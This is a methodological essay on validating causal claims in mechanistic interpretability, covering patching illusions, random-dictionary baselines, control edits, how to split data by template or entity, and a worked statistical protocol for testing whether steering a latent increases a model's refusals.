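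That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching normally uses directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their case. The test still doesn't work in this network, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves exactly the same remainder and also passes. This happens because the network outputs a single number, so only one direction is connected to the output. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 connected dimensions.

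Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching the learned MLP direction changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half of the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such directions probably overfit and should be tested on facts not used in training. A held-out test would address this objection, which doesn't apply to the experiment with names.

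The two teams agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed 4% of predictions through the MLP and 70% through the residual stream, and they also concluded that this MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The teams disagree about how to describe the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of a toy network can make the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. Calling a direction illusory in a real model therefore assumes that components such as MLPs and attention heads are the right units of explanation. Their evidence for this assumption is that different components seem to perform different functions, but the patching result alone doesn't establish that these are the right units.

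### Nonlinear maps that fit untrained networks

The search for a direction can only rotate the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens without that limit in causal abstraction, where researchers test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. An alignment map converts an activation into new coordinates, some of which represent an intermediate variable of the algorithm. The researchers replace those coordinates with their values from another prompt, convert the result back into an activation, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

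Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. Their assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can then recover the prompt from its activation, compute what the algorithm would do, and return an activation that produces that answer. The map does the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to convert the activation it receives into an output.

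In practice, a map can succeed even when the network can't do the task. The researchers used the same kind of name-completion sentences with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on held-out examples in randomly initialised models of every size. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the largest model's training, although that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

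These maps pass a held-out test because they learn a rule that applies to new sentences. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network exposes the problem. Linear maps were more informative because their accuracy rose with the model's own performance and became nearly perfect only after full training. Some alignments are hard to learn, though. In a simpler task, accuracy for one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% with every type of map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

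The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that models represent information linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

### Random dictionaries that support edits

Sparse autoencoders use linear directions, but a similar control raises doubts about some evidence for them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near random values.

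One of their tests changes a fact about a city while leaving other facts alone. The researchers encode the activation for "Paris" and train a mask that chooses which latent values to replace with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still state that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, with three training seeds, the average scores were:

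| Autoencoder | Editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept close to random starting values | 0.73 |
| Encoder frozen at random values | 0.64 |
| Decoder frozen at random values | 0.56 |

The paper's claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders on this test relies on the "soft-frozen" decoder in the second row. Each of its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r. But it can still learn a good deal, because it can become

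d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Two random directions in this activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction is substantial. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, the score fell to 0.68. The strictly frozen decoder did clearly worse than the trained one. Over 30 comparisons across models, layers and types of autoencoder, the trained version scored significantly higher in 20.

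Even so, 0.56 is high for a dictionary of random directions. The dictionary has 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so training the mask can probably find a combination close to the required change. That combination could also work on new sentences without any single latent representing a country. Researchers can train the same mask on a frozen random dictionary to measure how much of the editing ability comes from searching a large dictionary rather than from what the autoencoder learned.

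### When almost any edit has the effect

An edit can also work merely because it is large. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to stop three language models from revealing personal information memorised from synthetic medical notes. Their edit subtracted twice a latent's contribution, a stronger version of ablation. For each of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information, they chose the latent whose edit most reduced the log-probability of the true information on the discovery split, then measured that edit on separate data.

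In 17 of the 36 cases, the edit lowered the average log-probability by at least 0.3 on the evaluation data. But a random direction of the same size often lowered it by as much or more. Only one case met the researchers' full standard, which required at least five times the random direction's effect on both log-probability and a measure of how far the true tokens fell in the model's ranking. Three cases passed when the threshold was lowered to twice the random effect.

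The choice of control direction also matters. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the edit chosen to suppress names had only 37% of the effect of random directions, and all 20 directions taken from other latents in the same dictionary had stronger effects than the edit. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen direction had a larger effect than ordinary random directions, but a smaller effect than 14 of 20 directions from the dictionary. Other latents' directions are the more demanding control here, perhaps because the model is more sensitive to changes along directions that its activations normally use.

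### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if the edit passes all these controls, the feature may still be partly a product of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes. They inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call "stitching", and found that about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented something missing from the smaller one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and found that many latents in large dictionaries broke down into combinations of latents found in smaller ones.

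The effect of dictionary size is a separate problem from variation between training seeds, because it would remain even if every seed gave the same result. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for refusals, while a larger one has separate latents for refusing medical and legal questions. Ablating any of the three could have an effect that replicates on fresh prompts. Those results would all be correct, but they wouldn't show which latent is *the* refusal feature. Repeating the test with dictionaries of several sizes would show how much the conclusion depends on size. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for better units or choosing the size that suits the task.

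### Concepts that occur together

Sometimes two labels fit the data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". A single neuron determines whether it uses the masculine article "el". In the training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron could therefore represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model is biased, or "male", which would not.

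A random split leaves the two concepts perfectly correlated in both halves. Activating the neuron would produce "el" in the test split too, and both labels would still fit. To tell which label is right, the researcher needs sentences that separate the concepts, such as ones about female doctors and male teachers. In practice the correlation is rarely perfect, but a held-out sample from the same source will usually preserve it.

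The sufficiency assumption for text treatments rules out a similar problem. The corresponding assumption for edits is that any two edits that change the named concept by the same amount have the same average effect. If one edit along a "doctor" direction also changes gender and another does not, their effects can differ, so the label is not sufficient. Guo and colleagues derive an omitted-variable term that describes the related error in predicting an edit's effect from an association.

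Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing examples that are alike in other respects. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) matches particle-detector events on five other variables, including the number of pulses, the total charge and the particle's direction. It keeps a latent only if it still distinguishes the target concept in the matched sample. It then counts the latent as causal only if the effect of editing it is large enough, exceeds the effect of editing matched controls and is specific to the target concept. Matching works only for variables researchers have measured, and it can't separate "doctor" from "male" if no example has one without the other.

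### Why larger samples can make attribution harder

A bigger test split can increase the number of misleading findings. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) looks for unexpected effects of a treatment in a randomised trial by converting images or other unstructured data into latents and testing which ones the treatment changes. Many latents are entangled, which means they respond to more than one property, so a latent that mainly represents something the treatment doesn't affect may still change slightly. The paper argues that more of these entangled latents show statistically significant changes as the sample grows.

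For example, suppose the treatment changes one property, and 100 unrelated latents each respond slightly to it, so their averages shift by 0.05 standard deviations. The researcher tests 16,384 latents with a Bonferroni correction, which requires a difference of about 4.7 standard errors. With 1,000 units in each group, a shift of 0.05 is 1.1 standard errors, and we should expect none of the 100 to pass. With 40,000 units in each group, the same shift is 7.1 standard errors, and about 99 will pass.

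The treatment does change these latents, so they are not false positives in the usual sense. A stricter correction would only delay the problem until the sample was larger, and the same latents would pass again on a held-out set. The mistake is to report 100 separate effects when there is only one. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* proposes a recursive method, Neural Effect Search, to handle both multiple testing and entanglement.

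Researchers can also credit the effect of an edit to the wrong latent. If the output is linear in the activations and a latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the direction that matters, steering along it has 5% of the full effect. With enough prompts, even that effect will be statistically significant. Researchers should compare effect sizes and check whether a latent's weaker effect disappears when they remove the component it shares with a stronger latent.

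### Should researchers have to state their assumptions?

*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that many such mistakes persist because researchers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, researchers who use patching may assume that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and those who use sparse autoencoders may assume that the dictionary contains the model's true features. Researchers often support their conclusions by measuring how well the intervention works, which doesn't test these assumptions.

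The evidence for this comes from two audits. In the first, one person coded ten papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. Only two clearly separated them, and both were critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues.

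In the second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers but saw only the abstracts and basic information such as the venue and year. The audit reports that none of the papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract can't show whether the paper has one, so this result is weaker than it sounds. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation measure for an assumption, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

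The coders also disagreed often. They gave the same answer about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the question about validation measures. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would be easy to recognise. That may be partly true, but coders who see only abstracts have to guess, and their guesses will differ even if the papers are clear. The audits make it plausible that disclosure is rare, but they can't reliably estimate how rare.

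Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, how they identify it. The paper should list its assumptions, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the main ones failed. They acknowledge the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, and answer that authors who make no causal claims don't have to follow the protocol.

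This answer doesn't fully address O'Brien and colleagues' pragmatic view that it is enough for editing a feature to reliably change the behaviour. A well-designed experiment can support the causal claim "clamping this latent raises refusals" with few assumptions. The researcher needs to specify the edit, the outcome and the population, and show that the test prompts represent that population. Whether the edit uses a dormant pathway doesn't matter for this claim. Makelov and colleagues make the same point about editing facts in a model's weights. Such an edit is meant to change the model, so activating a dormant pathway is a problem only if someone concludes that the model had stored the fact there.

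The pragmatic view is right about control, provided that the test of whether an edit "reliably changes the behaviour" also counts its side effects. In the experiments on personal information, the edit that passed every test changed accuracy on three benchmarks, two of them medical, by at most one percentage point. Two edits that failed reduced accuracy by 12 to 34 points. A developer who looked only at the held-out drop in log-probability could have chosen an edit that badly damaged the model.

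Stated assumptions matter more when researchers use the result to predict something other than the effect of the edit they tested. For instance, the patch on GPT-2's MLP reliably weakened the model's preference for the correct name on new sentences. That might be enough for someone who wanted to apply the patch. But someone who concluded that the MLP supplies the name's position, and removed the layer to disable the behaviour, would probably find that the model could still do the task.

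## What must be held out, and how should the data be split?

A held-out test measures an edit's effect fairly only if the test prompts did not influence the edit or how the researcher measures its effect. The test prompts also have to differ from the discovery prompts in the ways the claim is meant to cover. For example, rewordings of the discovery prompts are not enough to test a claim about refusals in general.

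### Choices that can absorb test data

Someone studying a refusal latent makes at least seven choices before the final run, and test prompts can influence all of them:

| Choice | How test prompts can influence it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary training | The autoencoder's training text includes the test prompts |
| Latent selection | The researcher ranks latents by their activity or effects on test prompts |
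| Label | The researcher names the latent after reading the answers to test prompts |
| Layer and token position | The researcher edits wherever the effect on test prompts is largest |
| Edit strength | The researcher tries several strengths on test prompts and reports the best |
| Threshold | The researcher adjusts what counts as a refusal after seeing test answers |
| Output measure | The researcher tries several measures on test prompts and reports the clearest result |

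Leakage is worst when researchers make choices using the measured effects of edits on the test prompts, because this directly favours options whose effects are overestimated. Choices based on unedited activations usually leak less. Including the test prompts in dictionary training probably matters least, since the training objective ignores refusals and a few hundred prompts are a tiny part of the billions of tokens used to train a large released dictionary. Choosing a label after seeing the result doesn't change the estimate of τ, but it can make the result appear to confirm a hypothesis that was actually based on it.

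The number of options grows quickly when researchers make several choices together. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes a search over layers, several kinds of token, and dimension counts that are powers of two. With 32 layers, four token positions and eight dimension counts, such a search would have 1,024 options. For most tasks, the study uses 2,048 examples for training, 1,024 for validation and 1,024 for testing, which is more than enough for a search of this kind.

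It is easy to overlook that edit strength should be chosen on data separate from the evaluation prompts. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) build steering vectors from 80% of each dataset and evaluate them on 100 held-out prompts, half of which are meant to elicit the target behaviour. They try seven strengths, including zero, and report the one with the largest effect among those that keep the text fluent. They set the fluency limits on separate data but apparently chose the strength on the evaluation prompts.

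For toxic comments in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers report a reduction of 0.034 in the average toxicity score, with a standard error of about 0.035. If all six nonzero strengths had no effect and their errors were independent, the best of them would still show a reduction of about 0.045 on average. The real bias from picking the best strength should be smaller, because every strength is compared with the same unedited answers. The reported reduction wasn't statistically significant, but two results that the researchers call significant have lower confidence limits of only 0.004 and 0.011. Those two might not remain significant after a correction for the choice of strength.

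The choice of measure can reverse a result. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared rarely active latents in a trained dictionary with equally rare ones in a random dictionary. Ablating the trained latents changed the model's next-token probabilities 0.68 times as much as ablating the random ones. Dividing each effect by the size of the edit raised the ratio to 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who calculated both measures on the test split could report whichever fitted the hypothesis.

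### Overlap with the model's own training data

The language model may have seen the test prompts during its own training, particularly if they come from a public benchmark. This doesn't cause selection bias. The edited and unedited runs use the same weights, so the difference between them is still the edit's effect on those prompts.

Benchmark prompts may not represent the population. A model might have memorised a refusal to a famous jailbreak, and an edit could affect a memorised answer less than a new one. Writing new prompts will help with this, but holding out more prompts from the same benchmark won't.

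### Which token should the edit change?

A latent may be active at dozens of tokens. Researchers who measure its effect at only one usually pick the token where it is most active, but Noël points out that which token that is depends on the dictionary. Noël trained six dictionaries for each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same weights and differed in one fitting choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the training text, so a latent with a given index should mean roughly the same thing in each.

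Across 384 sequences of text, any two dictionaries had the same most active token for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Picking at random among the tokens where each latent was active would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B. More text lowered agreement because it added tokens to choose from. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536.

Noël then measured how much of the variation in effects came from apparent disagreement between dictionaries about particular latents. The share was 7.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B when each dictionary used its own tokens. At shared tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. A second way of picking shared tokens gave 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so the correction is less complete for that model. The comparison covers only latents active at a common token in all six dictionaries, which were 55% of those evaluated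 in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B.

The problem occurs in dictionaries released by Google as well as in small ones trained for the experiment. Across 15 pairs of Google's dictionaries, matched latents had the same most active token in 30% to 48% of cases. Yet four of the five published ablation studies that Noël reviewed did not report which token they used.

Using the most active token differs from an ordinary leak because a researcher can choose this rule before opening the test split, and the rule doesn't depend on the outcome. But the estimand then depends on the dictionary as well as the latent, so two studies of the same latent may measure different effects. Steering at every position avoids having to choose a token, though the first position should be left out because activations there are unusual. Including it changed the share of variance explained by one released dictionary from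 0.86 to −3.5.

### Prompts that share a template

Researchers often make prompts by inserting different words into a few templates. For example, a template might ask how to make a substance, with 50 substances to insert. If researchers split these prompts at random, both parts will contain the same templates and substances, and the test will mostly use new wordings of the same cases.

Suppose each latent's effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.1 but averages zero over all possible templates. A researcher measures the effects of 1,000 latents on ten templates, with enough prompts per template that other noise is negligible. Each latent's average effect over those ten templates then has a standard deviation of 0.1/√10, or about 0.03, and the largest of the 1,000 averages will be about 0.10. If the researcher splits the prompts at random, the test set will reproduce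 this figure however many prompts it contains, because it uses the same ten templates. The selected latent's expected effect on new templates is still zero.

Real models can be very sensitive to templates. *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (2024) reports how often older models had the right answer among their top ten guesses. The average score was 8.9 for a template that puts birth information in brackets after a name, 0.0 for "was born in" and 0.03 for "died in". The templates also test different facts, so wording may not be the only cause of the differences.

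The unit of splitting should match the claim:

| Unit held out | What both parts still share | What a successful test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Templates, entities and domains | The effect extends to new combinations of the same templates and entities |
| Entity | Templates and domains | The effect extends to new entities in familiar wordings |
| Template | Entities and domains | The effect extends to new wordings about familiar entities |
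| Domain | Only the general task | The effect extends to the domain held out |

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes that a model represents for entities such as cities, splits its data in two ways. One split divides the entities 50/25/25 into training, development and test sets and uses the same templates in all three. The other divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. A method could therefore pass the test on new entities and fail the one on new templates, or the reverse.

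Holding out both templates and entities supports a broader claim but uses more data. If a researcher reserves half the templates and half the entities for testing, only a quarter of the combinations have both a new template and a new entity. Another quarter can be used for discovery, and the remaining half have either a new template or a new entity, but not both.

The number of groups held out also matters. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) combines six template families with four pools of entities and relations, and holds out two whole families for testing. It reports uncertainty by family so that the largest family doesn't dominate. Testing on two families can show that an effect fails to transfer, but two are too few to estimate how much the effect varies among families. Likewise, a refusal study that discovers a latent on requests about weapons and tests it on requests about fraud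 supports a claim about fraud, but not about every harmful subject.

### When does ignoring the dependence do little harm?

Researchers who use double machine learning often put correlated units in the same fold. *On the Use of Cross-Fitting in Causal Machine Learning with Correlated Units* (Balkus, Laith and Hejazi, 2026) proves that this is usually unnecessary. Let f be the function whose average would give the effect if the true nuisance functions were known, and let f̂ be the same function with estimated nuisance functions. Cross-fitting has to make one error term negligible: the average of f̂ − f over the evaluation units, minus its expected value given the training data.

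If each of n units is correlated with at most C others, the variance of this term is at most about

2C × E[(f̂ − f)²] / n

Correlation can therefore increase the variance by at most a constant factor. The error term still shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error because f̂ approaches f as the sample grows.

In simulations with small samples, ignoring dependence between observations when splitting the data often worked better than accounting for it. When data were clustered in two ways, such as by row and column, ordinary random folds gave less bias and variance than folds that kept the clusters apart. When units were connected in a network, removing correlated units from the training folds discarded so much data that the estimates became worse.

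This result could help interpretability researchers who need nuisance functions, for example to study natural variation in recorded conversations. It doesn't justify random splits when the data determine the feature. The proof requires f̂ to approach a fixed f, but two searches that select different latents are not approximating the same function. The result for clustered data also assumes that clusters stay below a fixed size, but adding prompts to the same ten templates makes the clusters larger.

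Shared templates cause another difficulty. The theorem compares the evaluation average with its expected value given the training data. If the test prompts use the same templates as the training prompts, that expected value is the effect on those templates, not on new ones. In the example with 1,000 latents, the average of 0.10 would match the expected value exactly and still be wrong for the population.

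Balkus and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one source of bias. Confidence intervals must still account for correlation between units, and the paper cites earlier work showing that cross-validation gives a biased estimate of prediction error when units are correlated. Testing a discovered feature is more like estimating prediction error, because both measure how something chosen on one set of data performs on new cases.

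### Testing on a different kind of input

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined how much a discovered mechanism depends on the inputs used to find it. In their main task, a model reads five random tokens, a target token and ten more tokens. It then reads the first five again and must produce the target. The researchers grouped tokens into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data. Four conditions each used tokens from a single band, and a fifth, the control, mixed all four.

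The researchers searched five Pythia models for circuits, defined here as sets of connections between components. Using three fresh samples per condition, they found 75 circuits. Each sample had 1,500 sequences, split 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets. They chose the search threshold using only the control condition, to avoid tuning it to any one band.

The circuits contained different connections but performed similarly. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. To test whether connections found in only one condition were specialised, the researchers added them to the connections that all five conditions shared. Depending on the model, this raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on the original one. A circuit from one sample was also about as accurate on another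 sample from the same band.

If two splits select different components, that alone isn't evidence that the model works differently on them. Researchers should test each selection on the other split's data. This method can detect real differences. In small models trained to follow two separate rules, it found circuits that differed in both structure and function. On the copying task, however, it could miss advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

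In Pythia-1.4B, circuits also transferred less well from more common tokens to rarer ones (71.7% accuracy) than in the other direction (92.1%). A test set from the same frequency band as the discovery data wouldn't have revealed this drop. Token frequency is a mild change compared with a change of subject, so these results don't imply that a refusal latent would transfer from weapons to fraud.

The evaluation rule made an even larger difference. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Researchers should therefore choose the evaluation rule before looking at the test split.

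### Changing the contrast set

CircuitSteer compares prompts that show a behaviour with contrast prompts that don't. It selects latents in several layers that are active together and have similar decoder directions, then averages those directions into one steering vector per layer. Saadatinia and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the prompts.

Drawing both sets again from the same pools left the effects almost unchanged in Gemma-2-2B. The two circuits shared 77% of their combined connections for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. The steering vectors were more stable, with average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. However, two draws are too few to estimate the variation well.

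The researchers then kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts:

| Contrast prompts | Reduction in toxicity | Reduction in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| New draw from the same domain | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.118 | 0.000 |

Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the zeros to format, since the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and ordinary text is not. A latent that marks multiple-choice questions would look specific to sycophancy when the two are compared. But the new draw from the same domain also removed 80% of the effect, which the difference in format doesn't explain. Their claim that discovery is robust to new contrast examples is therefore too strong for sycophancy. Random resplits of one collection can make a method seem more stable than it is, because each resplit keeps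 the collection's format and sources.

### Sealed test sets in practice

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains a small adapter so that a language model can perform a task through fewer connections. Each run has 2,000 training prompts, 2,000 validation prompts and 1,000 sealed test prompts. The procedure removes connections, retrains the adapter and uses the validation prompts to decide whether to keep the change. A typical run made 32 such decisions, so its validation accuracy could easily have ended up higher than its accuracy on new prompts.

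The final circuits did only slightly worse on the sealed test prompts than on the validation prompts. All 96 came within 5 percentage points of full accuracy in validation, and 91 did in the test. The other five missed the limit by a median of 0.9 points. However, all three parts of the data use the same templates and word lists, so these results are evidence about new combinations of familiar material. The test prompts were also held out only for the main results, because a later analysis chose comparison circuits by matching their accuracy on those prompts.

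Senthil Kumar took two precautions worth copying. The first was to discard a pilot run because the prompts for monitoring the model's general ability overlapped with the test prompts. The second was to group the 96 runs into 32 task-model combinations for the statistical tests, since the three runs in each group share a model and data. Treating every run as independent would have given a p-value of about 10⁻²⁹, which greatly overstates the evidence.

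Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) split their data in a similar way in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They tested whether SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs, identifies the latents whose edits most change how GPT-2 Small responds to film reviews. They used one part of the data to fit probes and set the steering strength, a second to choose the probes' settings and a shortlist of 116 latents, and a third for SHAP scores and interventions. They acknowledge that one probe's accuracy on the second part is slightly optimistic because that part also determined the shortlist, but this does not affect the held-out interventions.

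Only six of the 15 main tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and even these depended on token position. For a small neural-network probe, SHAP scores correlated significantly with the size of steering effects (0.28) when the researchers steered only the last token, but not when they steered every token.

They also checked their output measure, the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The preference moved in the expected direction 77% of the time when they deleted a sentiment word from a review, and 70% of the time when they added a positive or negative clause. A researcher should make this check before the final test, because a measure that often misses obvious changes could also miss the effect of an edit.

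### A protocol for the refusal latent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether steering along a latent's direction makes a model refuse more harmful requests. The smallest effect of interest is 10 percentage points. The researcher writes 120 templates covering weapons, drugs, fraud and hacking, and makes ten prompts from each. The study could then proceed as follows, with illustrative numbers:

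1. Assign whole templates at random: 40 to discovery, 20 to selection and 60 to the test. This gives 400, 200 and 600 prompts. No substance, person or target named in a test prompt appears in the other two parts.
2. On the discovery prompts, rank the latents by activation differences and estimated effects, and keep the best 20.
3. On the selection prompts, run the actual edits. Choose up to three latents, one layer and one strength, check for side effects on ordinary requests, and compare the automatic refusal classifier with human judgements.
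4. Choose 59 control latents at random from those in the same dictionary that are active about as often as the candidates. Every edit adds a vector of the same length at every position after the first.
5. Write down the dictionary, latents, labels, layer, positions, strength, classifier threshold, outcome and analysis. Give the document to a third party, along with the test prompts if possible.
6. Run each test prompt once without an edit, once with each candidate and once with each control, always at temperature 0. With three candidates, this takes 600 × 63 = 37,800 runs.

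The main outcome for each prompt is 1 if the edit turns compliance into refusal, −1 if it does the reverse and 0 if nothing changes. The researcher averages this outcome within each template, which gives 60 values for each candidate. The estimated effect is the mean of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √60. Averaging within templates accounts for the similarity of prompts from the same template.

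With three candidates, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/3, or about 0.017, so an effect must be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. The candidate must also have a larger effect than all 59 controls. If the search were no better than choosing latents at random, a given candidate would have a 1 in 60 chance of this, which is also about 0.017.

For the power calculation, suppose the edit makes the model start refusing 14% of the prompts and stop refusing 4%. The average effect is 10 points and the variance of the outcome is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. If outcomes from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, then with k prompts per template and n prompts in total, the standard error is

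√(0.17 × (1 + 0.2(k − 1)) / n)

The power to distinguish the effect from zero depends heavily on the number of templates:

| Test templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 5.5 points | 28% |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 2.8 points | 88% |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 2.6 points | 93% |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 2.3 points | 98% |

Writing more templates improves precision more than adding prompts to existing ones. Treating the 600 prompts from 60 templates as independent would give a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 2.8, making the confidence intervals too narrow. These figures don't include the comparison with the controls. The researcher can estimate how much the controls' effects vary by first running the controls on the selection prompts.

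Suppose steering along one candidate raises refusals by 10 points, with a corrected interval from 3.3 to 16.7, and has a larger effect than every control. The researcher may conclude that steering this model along this direction, at this strength, increases refusals on new templates about the four subjects more than steering along comparable latents does. The result doesn't establish that the unedited model uses the latent to refuse, that "refusal" is a better label for it than "danger", or that the effect extends to other subjects.

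If the interval excludes zero but some controls have larger effects, many edits of this size probably increase refusals, and there is little reason to single out this latent. An interval from −4.7 to 8.7 points would suggest that any increase is smaller than the 10 points the study was designed to detect. An interval from −1.7 to 11.7 would be inconclusive. Neither interval would show that the latent plays no part in refusals.

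If a test fails and the researcher wants to try another edit strength, the 600 test prompts can join the discovery data, but testing the new edit requires new templates.
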